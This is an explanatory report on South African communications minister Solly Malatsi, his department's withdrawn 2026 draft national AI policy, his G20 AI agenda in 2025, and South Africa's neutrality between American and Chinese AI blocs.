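# Solly Malatsi on South Africa's national AI policy and the G20 AI agenda

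## Malatsi's office and his case for AI in South Africa

Solly Malatsi is South Africa's Minister of Communications and Digital Technologies, and his department (the DCDT) drafts the country's policy on artificial intelligence. In 2025, when South Africa held the rotating presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, he hosted its meetings on digital policy and AI. In April 2026 he published the country's first draft national AI policy, but withdrew it 16 days later because its reference list contained fictitious sources. As of December 2026, officials are still rewriting it, and South Africa has no national AI policy or AI law.

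Malatsi comes from Ga-Dikgale, in the northern province of Limpopo, and spent much of his career as a political spokesperson. He became a researcher for the Democratic Alliance (DA), long the main opposition party, in 2008, and then a spokesperson for the Western Cape's transport minister and for the mayor of Cape Town. He has sat in Parliament since May 2014. He was the DA's national spokesperson from June 2018 to November 2020 and again from August 2022 until he joined the government. The South African Government's official profile, *Mmoba Solomon "Solly" Malatsi, Mr*, lists degrees in administration and political studies. His portfolios in Parliament included sport, housing and communications.

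The African National Congress (ANC), in power since 1994, lost its majority in the 2024 election and formed a coalition, the Government of National Unity, with the Democratic Alliance (DA) and smaller parties. President Cyril Ramaphosa made Malatsi communications minister from 3 July 2024. He was the first person from outside the ANC to hold the post in the democratic era, as Sehloho noted in *Solly Malatsi appointed as South Africa's new communications minister* (2024). Mondli Gungubele, the ANC minister he replaced, stayed on as his deputy, IT-Online reported. Malatsi has also been a deputy federal chairperson of the DA since 2023. The party congress re-elected him in April 2026, two days after the draft policy appeared, and the DA's *DA announces Leadership Election Results* (2026) lists him as the third of three deputies.

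### The minister's powers

In his budget speech of 12 May 2026, *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2026/27*, Malatsi called the department an "ecosystem enabler". He told Parliament that its job is to make policy, prepare legislation and coordinate others, not to build every tower or deliver every digital service.

He has little money to do otherwise. The department's allocation for 2026/27 is R2.549 billion, of which R1.749 billion goes to public bodies such as the telecoms regulator, the post office and the public broadcaster. About R800 million remains for everything else. The total a year earlier was R2.545 billion, according to the Parliament of South Africa, so the budget grew by R4 million but shrank after inflation.

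The ministry oversees eleven state-owned entities. Malatsi told Mzekandaba (2026), in *Malatsi details persistent headaches at portfolio depts*, that they suffer from unstable leadership and weak governance, and that many risk running out of cash. Two of them matter for his AI plans. Nemisa trains people in digital skills, and the State IT Agency supplies government with technology. In the May 2026 speech, Malatsi named both among the bodies he had put under investigation over the past year, but said the IT agency was improving. In the department itself, three of the six deputy director-general posts had no permanent holder until June 2026, though the post for digital society and economy, the branch nearest to AI, did (Mzekandaba, *Comms department gets full complement of DDGs*, 2026).

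Malatsi has stronger powers over telecoms than over AI. In telecoms he can issue a "policy direction", formal guidance that the regulator must consider when it makes rules. One draft direction would let global companies meet their duties under South Africa's transformation laws by paying for skills training, support for small firms or shared infrastructure, according to the Parliament of South Africa's *Unrevised Hansard* (2025). He can also introduce or withdraw bills in Parliament, and in November 2024 he withdrew one on the public broadcaster. He cannot issue an equivalent policy direction on AI because there is no AI statute that would allow it. General laws, such as those on data protection, do apply to AI systems, but other bodies enforce them.

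Malatsi is not the only member of government directing AI policy. In November 2026, after a visit to Silicon Valley, Ramaphosa ordered a multi-sector plan to turn the country into an AI hub, due within 90 days of the delegation's return. The South African Government's *Statement on the Cabinet meeting of Wednesday, 25 November 2026* (2026) lists a clear division of institutional responsibilities among the plan's tasks. The government presumably included this task because not everyone agrees that AI is Malatsi's responsibility.

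### From framework to law

South African policy usually passes through several published stages before anyone has to obey it. For AI they look like this:

| Stage | What has happened | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion document | The department published one in April 2024, before Malatsi's time | Nobody |
| Framework | The department released it for comment in August 2024 | Nobody |
| Draft policy | Cabinet cleared it in March and April 2026; it appeared on 10 April; Malatsi withdrew it | Nobody |
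| Final policy | Not reached | Government departments, as a Cabinet decision; no private company |
| Act of Parliament | Not reached | Everyone within its scope, with penalties that courts can enforce |

Pretorius, Ongeso and colleagues (2024), lawyers at Bowmans, set out much the same sequence and expected a final policy to lead eventually to legislation. The *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Framework for South Africa* (2024) presents itself only as a first step towards a policy. A company that ignored the framework or the draft broke no rule. Even a final policy would mostly set out what officials should do next, including which laws to write.

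The minister also needs Cabinet's approval to move a policy from one stage to the next. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), Cabinet had to approve the draft before it could be published in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, and the public had until 10 June to comment. Malatsi announced the withdrawal on 26 April, and Cabinet approved it in June, as reported in SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The notice that formally withdrew the draft, reproduced in ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), is dated 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to end.

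Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the new version is due before Cabinet by March 2027 and that public comment will open only after that. If the public again gets two months to respond, a final policy before the middle of 2027 looks unlikely, and an Act would normally come later. Members of the parliamentary portfolio committee that oversees the department may not want to wait. In November, Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that they were considering a dedicated AI Act.

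### The argument, 2024 to 2026

Malatsi made his first long statement on AI as minister on 7 October 2024, three months into the job, at a telecoms conference in the Kruger National Park. To use AI fully, he said, South Africa had to "get the basics right", which meant removing the barriers that keep the poorest communities offline and giving people the skills to use AI. That line comes from Odendaal's report *AI embraced, but need to get basics right, says Malatsi* (2024) but is not in Malatsi's prepared text, *Southern Africa Telecommunication Networks and Applications Conference*, so he seems to have added it on the day.

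The prepared text is more optimistic about AI. Malatsi wrote that AI "is here, shaping our present" and that South Africa was an active contributor to it. He pointed to AI hubs at two universities, in Johannesburg and Tshwane, and promised to expand them across the country. He tied AI to privacy, human rights and dignity, and promised steps to lower the cost of data and devices. From the start, then, he argued both that AI had already arrived and that most South Africans needed other things before it could help them.

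At a Google event on 5 August 2025, Malatsi said AI was "no longer on the horizon", citing the South African Revenue Service (SARS), which uses it to catch fraud and stop illicit refunds. He warned that careless use could automate bias and reinforce inequality, and he called for "South African AI for South Africa", trained on local data and able to work in local languages. TechAfrica News' *Minister Malatsi Calls for a United, Inclusive Approach to AI* (2025) also reports that he referred to a draft AI policy unveiled earlier that year, but no draft appeared in the Gazette until April 2026.

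The tax example is fairly well supported. Ramaphosa said AI in fraud detection and verification had helped SARS stop more than R95 billion in improper refunds and recover R20 billion in revenue, according to The Citizen's *Ramaphosa commits to using AI and tech to bolster crime-fighting efforts*. The Citizen reported that Edward Kieswetter, then the head of SARS, told a G20 side event that nine days into a filing season, the service had assessed 65% of taxpayers without asking them for a return. Neither man said how much of the R95 billion the older checks would have caught without AI. SARS also answers to the finance minister, so Malatsi's best example of AI in public service comes from outside his own ministry.

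By July 2026, Malatsi had turned to how government talks to citizens. His speech to the *Government Social Media Summit* is the fullest version of his argument. Officials now use social media data to learn what people want, and AI makes that faster. But "you cannot listen to a citizen you have not connected", he said, and people who are offline are missing from both the data and the conversation. A state that moves its services online for people with good phones, cheap data and fluent English has built "a premium service layer for the already included", so he argued that digital-first must not become digital-only. Speaking ahead of local elections, he said AI could translate information and spot needs sooner, but would also make false content easier to produce.

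In the same speech, Malatsi said he would rather see social media companies police themselves, and would regulate "where it is necessary". This hints at his instincts on regulation, though he was not talking about AI developers.

### What he announced and what arrived

The best-documented result is a rise in sales of entry-level smartphones after the government dropped an excise duty on them in 2025. The department worked with the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, to measure the effect. Malatsi told Parliament in May 2026 that these sales had fallen by 7.9% a month in the nine months before the change, then grew by 3.7% a month from April to December 2025. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the turnaround the tax cut caused. Shoppers who saw the cut coming had a reason to wait for it, and the second period ends with Christmas shopping, while the first ends in March.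 If the monthly rates compound, sales first fell by more than half and then rose by 39%, which leaves them about a third below where they started.

On skills, Malatsi reported that eight "cyberlabs" had been launched in 2025/26 with state entities and private partners, and promised ten more for 2026/27. He said the labs offer digital training to "thousands of young people", but not how many had finished a course or what they did afterwards. He also did not mention the new AI hubs he had promised in 2024.

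Broadband is the largest item with a budget figure. SA Connect, the state programme for universal fast internet, received R710 million over the medium term in the 2025/26 budget, according to the Parliament of South Africa. Malatsi did not mention SA Connect in the 2026 budget speech, so he gave no count there of the homes, schools or clinics that the money has connected.

Online government services are further behind. The South African Government's *Minister Solly Malatsi welcomes launch of Roadmap for the Digital Transformation* records his support in 2025 for a plan to change how people reach essential services. The plan is part of a reform programme that Ramaphosa launched, so Malatsi shares this work too. In August 2025 he told Manyane, in *G20 Summit*, that the country was laying the groundwork for digital identity, secure payments and an integrated service portal. Eleven months later,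 he still used the words "possible to imagine" when describing MyMzansi, the project meant to give citizens a single point of access. He gave no launch date or user numbers.

### Does connectivity have to come first?

Malatsi himself cites the figure that is most awkward for the argument. In the May speech, he cited a study for the Development Bank of Southern Africa that found only 2.2% of South African households now fall in the "true connectivity access gap". *Digital access alone not enough to unlock SA's connectivity potential* (SAnews, 2026) repeats the figure. If a lack of networks were what kept people from AI, the problem would be nearly solved.

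Malatsi accepts this. His case has moved from coverage to what he calls meaningful connectivity, which means that people can afford to go online often, have a capable device, and have the skills to benefit. This argument is better but harder to check. His published speeches of October 2024, May 2026 and July 2026 contain no data price and no estimate of how many adults have basic digital skills. The smartphone numbers are the nearest thing to evidence on affordability, and they suggest that price matters but don't show how many people it still excludes. The department is reviewing its connectivity targets, with World Bank support, so that they cover affordability, devices and active use. His claim that cost and skills are now the main barriers is plausible, but it remains unmeasured without numbers of that kind.

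His tax example also does not fit well with the word "first". SARS makes its automatic assessments from data that third parties supply, so a taxpayer with no smartphone still gets one. AI used in the back office can be useful before everyone is online. Getting people online first makes much more sense for chatbots, portals and the social media monitoring he discussed in July 2026, because people who are offline get no benefit from them.

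It also does little to explain the slow pace of AI policy, since drafting a policy doesn't require fibre. In late 2024 the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, argued in *Artificial intelligence regulation in South Africa* that the country "urgently needs" its own regulation to guide the use of AI. Malatsi told Manyane in August 2025 that the government was finalising its AI policy, and in October he said in an interview for Mzekandaba's *Malatsi vows to finalise SA’s AI policy* (2025) that a final version was getting closer. The version released in April 2026, some 20 months after the framework, was a first draft for comment.

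The harshest criticism comes from the ANC, Malatsi's coalition partner and electoral rival. In July 2025 its study group on communications accused the department of "regression in critical policy areas" and of leaving behind a pro-poor digital agenda that the ANC had built (ANC's *Statement on the Budget Vote* (2025)). The complaint concerns digital policy in general, and the party has an obvious interest in making it. The ANC's own start on AI was shaky too. Pretorius and colleagues reported in 2024 that some readers found the discussion document the department published under Gungubele "riddled with errors and unfinished thoughts". Kieswetter thought haste was the bigger danger. He told the G20 side event that policy running too far ahead of practice may suppress experiments with new technology.

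## What Malatsi asked of the G20 and of global AI rules

South Africa's presidency of the G20 ran from December 2024 to November 2025 and gave Malatsi a much larger audience than he had at home. The G20 can't make law. Officials spend a year negotiating texts, ministers and leaders approve them, and each government then decides how far to act on them. Malatsi could get his wording into those texts and secure any money or help other governments chose to offer.

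### How the two groups worked

The Digital Economy Working Group is the G20's standing group of officials and ministers on digital policy. It belongs to the "sherpa track", the part of the G20's work that leaders' personal representatives run. Its four priorities under South Africa's G20 presidency were getting people online, digital public infrastructure (shared state systems such as digital identity and payments), small businesses, and AI. The group met in Gqeberha, in the Eastern Cape, in April 2025 and again in June, and its ministers met in Cape Town on 29 September.

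South Africa added a second body, the AI Task Force, whose full name also includes data governance and innovation for sustainable development. Gungubele, Malatsi's deputy, told a Task Force meeting that the body's duty was to "coordinate, track, and advise" so that every part of the G20 would use consistent language on AI. When the tourism group proposed an AI hackathon, for instance, Malatsi's department supported it. Ministers held a separate Task Force meeting on 30 September.

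Outside organisations, which the G20 calls knowledge partners, wrote many of the papers. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, prepared a toolkit on AI and inequality. Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town think tank, supplied survey data on internet use as well as research for workshops on deepfakes, according to its *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda* (2025). Their help let a department with little money produce a lot of documents in a year. But most of the AI "outcomes" of 2025 are papers like these, written for the South African presidency rather than negotiated by G20 governments.

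### The case for African inclusion

Malatsi set out his argument most fully in Gqeberha on 7 April 2025, in *Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group*. He began by saying that an AI system depends on the data behind it, and that developers train most models on a tiny fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, mainly English. Speakers of the others therefore get worse tools or none, which "threatens to exclude billions from the AI-driven digital economy". He asked G20 members to support AI in low-resource languages, those with too little digital text or speech to train AI systems well, and to share the data and tools needed to build it. SAnews' *SA advocates for linguistic equity in AI at G20* (2025) led with that appeal.

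Malatsi's inference from 7,000 languages to billions of people is weak, because most of those languages have few speakers, and many of their speakers also use a larger language that AI handles better. He gave no estimate of how many people have no usable AI in any language they speak. His argument doesn't depend on the number being in the billions, though, because a clinic chatbot that works in English but fails in Tshivenda is a problem for South Africa however many people are affected worldwide.

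Malatsi argued that better language data would not be enough because African countries also lack trained people and infrastructure. His answer was an "AI for Africa" initiative to build skills and create datasets and infrastructure, with support from G20 members, UN agencies and African institutions. He also asked members to consider a fund for digital entrepreneurs in underserved regions, and mentioned "a possible global fund for AI and digital innovation" that others had suggested. ITWeb Africa's *Ahead of G20 Summit, SA pushes for an innovation fund* reported this as a call to set one up, which is stronger than what he said.

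He also wanted Africa to have a say in the rules. At the Task Force meeting in Cape Town, he said Africa should be "an active shaper of global AI governance", as quoted by Daily Maverick (2025), and not only a consumer of imported technology. This demand is separate from better AI for African languages, although Malatsi tends to treat them as one. A country can have either without the other. For example, it could have good isiZulu models from an American company but no influence over how that company behaves.

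In June he spent more time on evidence. Research ICT Africa's *Minister Malatsi sets bold digital agenda at G20 Working Group meeting* quotes his argument for better statistics on why people stay offline: "We cannot address what we do not measure". He also asked delegates not to frame their work only in "the language of policies and frameworks". His closing speech on 29 September was mostly a list of frameworks, guidelines and toolkits. In *Opening address G20 Digital Economy Working Group*, he called these "practical instruments for action". He asked for investment in local language models and open-source tools, and said AI must "serve people, not replace them".

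### How many people are offline?

Malatsi argues in his G20 speeches, as he does on domestic policy, that people need affordable internet before AI can help them. In April he cited a figure from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, that roughly 2.9 billion people have no internet access. He used the same figure in Cape Town in September.

The figure of 2.9 billion was out of date. It matched the ITU's estimate for 2021, but the ministers' text of 29 September, which Malatsi's own department had published, gave about 2.6 billion. The ITU's estimate for 2025, published that November, was 2.2 billion. Malatsi could not have known that number, but compared with it, he overstated the problem by about a third.

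Malatsi's explanation of the cause is better supported. As he does in South Africa, he blamed cost and skills more than missing networks. The G20 Working Group's official issue note likewise reports that many low- and middle-income countries have over 90% broadband coverage but very low use.

### The risks he names

In April Malatsi listed bias, misinformation and concentration of power as harms that governments should prevent, citing algorithms that show racial or gender bias in hiring, lending or policing. In June he added deepfakes. On 29 September he spoke of misinformation and harmful content from generative AI, and the next day he warned that AI without oversight could deepen inequality. His remedies were mostly shared good practice, digital literacy and technical standards.

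Malatsi names concentration of power as a risk but says almost nothing more about it, although it is the risk closest to his own argument. If a few companies in two countries own the leading models and the computers that run them, better African datasets could make Africa a more useful supplier to those companies without giving it more control.

The April and 29 September speeches don't mention people losing control of AI systems or someone using AI to cause mass casualties, and neither do the published accounts of his June and 30 September speeches. He came closest a year later, in a speech at a government technology conference in Durban. In that speech, *National Digital Sovereignty Agenda*, Malatsi (2026) referred to "serious conversations" about how fast AI is evolving and "the future risks to humanity it poses", as background when introducing the conference's theme of digital sovereignty.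 In the G20 speeches, he mainly warns that Africans will miss out on AI or that AI will treat them unfairly.

### What the G20 gave him

Each Cape Town meeting ended with a chair's statement, a summary that the host country issues in its own name. The year before, under Brazil's presidency, the digital ministers had adopted a joint declaration in Maceió. The table compares the two Cape Town statements, the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025) and *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), with what Malatsi had asked for or promoted.

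| What Malatsi wanted | What the chair's statements contain |
|---|---|
| Shared data and tools for low-resource languages | Encouragement to develop local language models; datasets in local languages are "essential", but access must respect ownership, copyright and fair pay |
| Skills, datasets and infrastructure for Africa | A promise to "promote access" to computing power, training and datasets, with no amount, supplier or date |
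| Discussion of a global fund for AI | No such fund; encouragement of "voluntary contributions" of money and expertise |
| The AI for Africa Initiative | "Acknowledged" as a "voluntary platform" |
| UNESCO's toolkit on AI and inequality | "Noted" as a practical resource |
| UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which helps governments write AI policy | "Welcomed" |
| Sharing of approaches to regulation | Encouragement to exchange good practice; every jurisdiction keeps the right to regulate AI itself |

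In texts like these, governments "welcome" what they approve of, and "note" or "acknowledge" what they accept exists but don't want to commit to further. By that standard, the assistance facility received the strongest support, and it costs G20 members nothing because UNESCO runs it. South Africa itself turned out to need this kind of help. Less than seven months after announcing the facility, Malatsi withdrew his own draft AI policy.

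When the texts mention technology transfer or knowledge sharing, they usually add that it happens "on voluntary and mutually agreed terms". This wording protects the companies and governments that own the technology, and it makes Malatsi's request for shared tools depend on their willingness to share.

Malatsi had asked members to share language data. The Task Force statement adds that access should respect traditional knowledge and local ownership and allow for fair remuneration, and an annex encourages technology companies to contribute to national AI development where they "extract data value". Sharing works against isiXhosa speakers if a foreign developer can simply download recordings of them. The conditions make sharing slower, but they make the clause more useful to Africa by giving communities something to bargain with.

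Neither statement explains why ministers did not adopt a declaration. The most likely reason is that at least one member would not sign the joint text, since that is usually when a host issues a chair's statement, but neither statement names a member that refused. Officials seem to have been negotiating a common text. The published list of annexes still contains a European Union drafting note about annexes that did not match "para 39", although the published paragraphs have no numbers. The Task Force statement mostly reports what "the meeting" noted or supported, then switches to "We will promote access to computing power in African countries". In a declaration, "we" would mean the G20's members, but in a chair's summary it's unclear who is making this promise, which is the most concrete one on AI in either document.

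The wording may also have softened late in the process. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, told the Task Force meeting that it supported the chair's statement for recognising the need for "equal participation of all nations" in shaping AI. The published version uses "meaningful participation". "Equal" is much closer to what Malatsi had been asking for, but the South Centre might have been paraphrasing rather than working from an earlier draft.

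Malatsi described the outcome more positively, telling ministers on 29 September that they had "moved beyond declarations of intent" to frameworks that would support real progress. The frameworks do exist, and even a small ministry could start using them immediately. But governments are not required to use them, and the statements include no way to check whether they do.

### After the Cape Town meetings

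Gungubele launched the AI for Africa Initiative the day after Malatsi's Task Force speech, Daily Maverick reported. The African Union developed it with the South African presidency. Because the African Union is itself a member of the G20, the initiative is more likely to last beyond 2025 than most of the papers. But it has no set amount of funding or computing power, so it is hard to say what would count as delivering it.

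The United States then boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025, and South Africa secured a leaders' declaration over American objections. American opposition was a particular problem for AI because many of the companies that could supply computing power or models to Africa are American. Their government had not agreed to the declaration, so nobody could use it to press them.

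The chair closed the September statement by looking forward to the American G20 presidency. Before the United States took over on 1 December, President Donald Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. The previous host normally helps shape the next year's agenda, so South Africa lost the usual way to keep African languages and computing power on it.

### Neutrality between Washington and Beijing

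By mid-2026 Malatsi faced a more direct question about global AI rules: whether South Africa would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that in early August Malatsi rejected the idea that the country must align with either.

Pax Silica is an American declaration on the AI supply chain, covering chips, energy and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories by August 2026, none of them African, according to TechCentral's *South Africa's AI neutrality has not yet been tested* (2026). China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*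 (2026). South Africa is a founding member, along with about nine other African countries.

South Africa belongs to WAICO but not to Pax Silica. Malatsi told TechCentral that WAICO carries no binding commitments and that the country "is not choosing sides". He would not confirm that anyone had approached South Africa about Pax Silica, and said the government would consider a request on its merits if one came. That is a fair reply, since a country can't be blamed for not joining a group that hasn't asked it, but it also means that nobody has tested his neutrality yet.

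The practical objection is that South Africa relies on foreign companies for advanced AI chips and the leading models. If the United States reserves the best chips for trusted partners, a country outside the partnership may get fewer of them, or get them later, whatever its stated foreign policy. American officials have begun to describe the choice in these terms. One told Reuters, in a remark TechCentral quotes, "You can't have it both ways." A leaked draft letter from the State Department warns countries that signed another American AI statement against also joining WAICO, the Chinese body. South Africa did not sign that statement, but the letter shows how Washington regards WAICO membership. Malatsi's withdrawn draft policy admitted that dependence on rival superpowers left the country exposed.

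When TechCentral asked him about the chip problem, Malatsi replied, "Neutrality allows us to approach all considerations free from geopolitical barriers". He added that the government would keep seeking access to the best available technology, and that investment by global technology companies showed confidence in its approach.

The first part doesn't answer the question, because the barriers are American export rules, which South Africa can't remove by declaring itself neutral. The point about investment is stronger. Microsoft opened a data centre in South Africa in 2019, and Amazon and Google are building there too. Malatsi has also dealt with both American and Chinese companies. In August 2025 he praised Google's work on African languages, TechAfrica News reported. He visited the headquarters of the Chinese firms Huawei and Honor that year, as Techsoma Africa reported, and spoke at a Huawei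 event in July 2026. So far, refusing to choose has done the country little visible harm. But many of these investments predate Pax Silica, so they are weak evidence about who will get scarce chips in 2027.

In August 2026, IT-Online described South Africa's position as a "precarious balancing act". Cheap Chinese models could help a developing economy raise productivity, while much of South African business depends on Western capital. For now a company can use both. That gets harder if Chinese and Western technologies stop working together, or if either side penalises the other's customers.

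Malatsi's word, "neutral", also differs from the foreign ministry's, "non-aligned". In June 2026 the American ambassador complained that South Africa could not call itself non-aligned while hosting an Iranian deputy foreign minister. The foreign ministry, DIRCO, replied in *Non-alignment must not be conflated with neutrality* (2026). "Non-aligned" fits South Africa's conduct better, because a non-aligned country can still join a Chinese-led body when that suits its interests. But both ministries refuse to take sides, so the disagreement may be only verbal. Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) had already described South Africa's foreign policy as non-aligned but giving priority to the China-led BRICS group, and thought an early accommodation with Washington unlikely.

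About 70% of newly mined platinum comes from South Africa, as does some 38% of manganese, and Pax Silica's members want secure supplies of critical minerals. Tech Policy Press argued that this gives the country unusual leverage, and that the draft policy wasted it by not specifying what South Africa wanted in return for market access. The argument probably overstates how easily the country could use that leverage. Malatsi does not control mining policy, and a threat to withhold minerals would hurt South African mines long before it hurt chip factories. Still, South Africa has to know what terms it wants if it is to stay neutral and get good terms from both sides.

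### Silicon Valley, November 2026

Four months after South Africa joined the Chinese-led body, Malatsi travelled with Ramaphosa's delegation to California. His department was redrafting the AI policy at the time (Patel, *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*, 2026). The delegation arrived on 14 November for a week of meetings with technology companies, investors and universities. The government said the aims were to learn about AI and its risks, attract investment and protect the country's "digital sovereignty" and "policy autonomy" (South African Government, *President Cyril Ramaphosa arrives in Silicon Valley*, 2026). The talks at Microsoft covered the company's investment in South Africa, control over data, and skills (SAnews, *President explores deeper AI, technology partnerships with Silicon Valley giants*, 2026).

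Ramaphosa made a case at Stanford University similar to the one Malatsi had made in Cape Town. "We no longer just want to be recipients of those technologies", he said, according to Xinhua's *South Africa seeks bigger role in global AI value chain* (2026). He welcomed foreign data centres but expected them to open opportunities for local businesses and researchers. Ramaphosa came closer to setting terms than Malatsi did in his replies on neutrality, though he did not say how many jobs, or how much computing time for universities, a data centre should provide.

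Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the Presidency who held Malatsi's communications post in 2022, explained the follow-up to reporters in San Jose. In SAnews' *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes* (2026), she too argues that South Africa's languages and needs should shape AI. She said the visit's results would feed into a committee of ministers on digital transformation, and that the government was still discussing whether the country needed guidelines or a policy framework for AI. By then, Malatsi's department had been working on a policy for more than two years.

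## What the draft national AI policy proposed

The 2024 *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* is a short list of goals with little about who would carry them out. It has twelve "strategic pillars", but some reports give nine, probably because the contents page omits the three on human control of technology, professional responsibility, and cultural and human values. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks national AI policies, also counts twelve in its database entry, *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026).

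The framework drew 32 submissions. The draft policy's reference list names 28 of them, including those from Microsoft, Huawei, the Banking Association, the state power company Eskom and a university centre for child law. Officials did not summarise what any of the senders had asked for. A published critique, the Press Council's *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, criticised the framework for assigning no specific responsibilities and leaving the funding of new structures unclear. In the draft policy, the department assigned responsibilities at length but still allocated no money for them.

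The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is 86 pages long and has six pillars: skills, inclusive growth and jobs, responsible governance, ethical and inclusive AI, culture and international integration, and human-centred deployment. These pillars contain 14 "building blocks". Twelve of them were pillars in the department's 2024 framework, and the other two cover start-ups and global collaboration. The main addition was a set of new institutions.

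Malatsi signed the notice that published the draft, and Omega Shelembe, the department's acting director-general, signed the foreword. The draft is therefore the department's text, approved by Cabinet, and not Malatsi's own words. His statement on publication day, reported in The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* (2026), was more modest than the draft. He backed stronger oversight where risks are higher, and said that AI could deepen inequality "if left unguided" and that a national policy should not regulate every use of AI.

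### Seven new bodies

| Proposed body | Its job | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or Office | Coordinate AI policy and track progress | Whether it is a state entity or a more independent non-profit company |
| AI Ethics Board | "Enforce ethical governance" on bias, privacy and fairness | What it can do to anyone who ignores it |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Check compliance, audit systems and issue certificates | Which law gives it power, and what penalties it can impose |
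| AI Ombudsperson | Let people challenge AI-driven decisions and get redress | Whether its rulings bind companies |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate victims of AI where liability is hard to determine | Who pays in, and which losses count |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance safety research and write guidelines with foreign counterparts | Whether it can test a model before release |
| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Raise the efficiency of services across "government and society" | What data it collects, and who may see it |

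Existing regulators would keep their own areas. The Information Regulator would handle personal data, the Competition Commission would watch digital markets, and financial regulators would cover AI in finance. ICASA, the telecoms and broadcasting regulator, would get a larger role, including the power to require impact assessments from its licensees. The department would coordinate a National AI Regulatory Forum, bringing these bodies together with the central bank, the trade department and a state research council. Under the draft, the Human Rights Commission would monitor AI for bias, but the draft does not list it or any of the seven new bodies as members of the Forum.

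The draft gives these bodies overlapping powers. Both the Ethics Board and the Regulatory Authority would conduct audits. The Authority would issue certificates, but a later passage assigns certification of "high-stakes" systems to an unnamed independent body. The department's own duties include "the governance and regulation of AI, as well as the regulation of AI". The draft calls the Authority a "Council" in one section, and the paragraph on the Commission's legal form discusses "the Board", probably because it was copied from the entry on the Ethics Board. The draft describes both the Commission and the Monitoring Centre as a "nerve-centre".

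TechCentral counted seven new bodies in the draft policy. In *Putting AI to work for South Africans*, Fourie (2026), an economist at Stellenbosch University, counted at least eight, perhaps because he included the Forum.

The Regulatory Authority is also hard to reconcile with what officials had told Parliament. They said on 24 February that the government had decided against a single AI regulator and would spread oversight among existing ones, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Six weeks later, the department published a plan to add an AI regulator to the existing ones. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the new body would not be the only regulator, but a company reading both would not know which regulator would oversee it.

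### Risk, explanation and human control

The department took the idea of regulating by risk partly from the European Union's AI Act. Systems that could do more harm would face stricter rules, and the timetable refers to "unacceptable", high, medium and low risk. The draft's examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring, policing, healthcare, and the control of water systems and power grids. It has no test for deciding a new system's risk level, and it names no use that would be unacceptable. It mentions licences for high-risk systems only as an option.

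High-risk systems would have to meet a standard of "sufficient explainability", meaning people can understand how a system reached its output well enough to challenge it. Government systems would face a higher standard than private ones. Requiring only sufficient explainability is sensible, because a full technical account of a large model would help almost nobody who had been refused a loan. But the draft doesn't specify who decides what is sufficient. It also tells regulators not to reject every "black box", a system whose inner workings people can't follow. In February, Baker McKenzie had understood that officials were ruling out opaque systems in high-impact settings.

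Officials wrote that AI should not replace human decisions, particularly in critical government functions. Critical systems would need "safety brakes" and would always stay under human control. Consumers could choose to deal with a person "where feasible". The department would study how much human oversight different uses of AI need and publish the results.

The draft wrongly presents reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers, as a way to keep a "human in the loop". The method can change how a model behaves, but it doesn't involve a person when the finished system refuses a benefit or flags a patient. Two experts, Thaldar and Pillay, wanted "substantive improvements" to the blanket human-in-the-loop rule, according to Business Report (2026). They have a point about applying the rule to everything. If a person must review every routine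 decision, reviewers will tend to approve whatever the system recommends, and the rule then adds cost without much control.

### Languages, data and hardware

The draft's language proposals match Malatsi's G20 case for African languages fairly closely. The department proposed research into models for underserved languages, AI translation between all 12 official languages, and easier access for developers to the public broadcasters' archives. Those archives could be very useful because low-resource languages lack speech data such as years of radio in isiXhosa or Tshivenda. The draft doesn't specify what developers would pay for the archives, or whether a foreign company could use them on the same terms as a South African university.

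The passages on data contradict each other. One says that "non-private" data must be a public good, available for wide use. The next sentence also calls "local personal data" a public good. Elsewhere the department promises to strictly enforce the data protection law, POPIA, which restricts the use of personal data. This may be careless drafting, but it would matter a great deal if an official took the wording literally when deciding what data to give the Monitoring Centre.

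The draft used "data sovereignty" mostly to mean keeping South Africans' data under South African control, including when the government buys foreign technology. It recommended using foreign cloud providers to save money and electricity, then added "a contrary view" that relying on them puts sensitive data at risk. It also called for plans to reduce dependence on hardware from the United States and China because of their rivalry. The department proposed national data centres, regional "AI factories" and shared supercomputers, but gave no figure for how much computing power the country needs. It also did not explain how domestic data centres would reduce dependence on foreign hardware if their chips still came from abroad.

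### The most capable models

The draft addresses the most capable general-purpose models in three sentences, all in the part on research and innovation rather than the section on safety. Officials wrote that "highly capable AI foundation models" would need further policy, and that some pose "unpredictable risks" and need different regulatory thresholds. They proposed no threshold and no duty to test such models before release or to report serious incidents. The Safety Institute's listed tasks are research and guidance.

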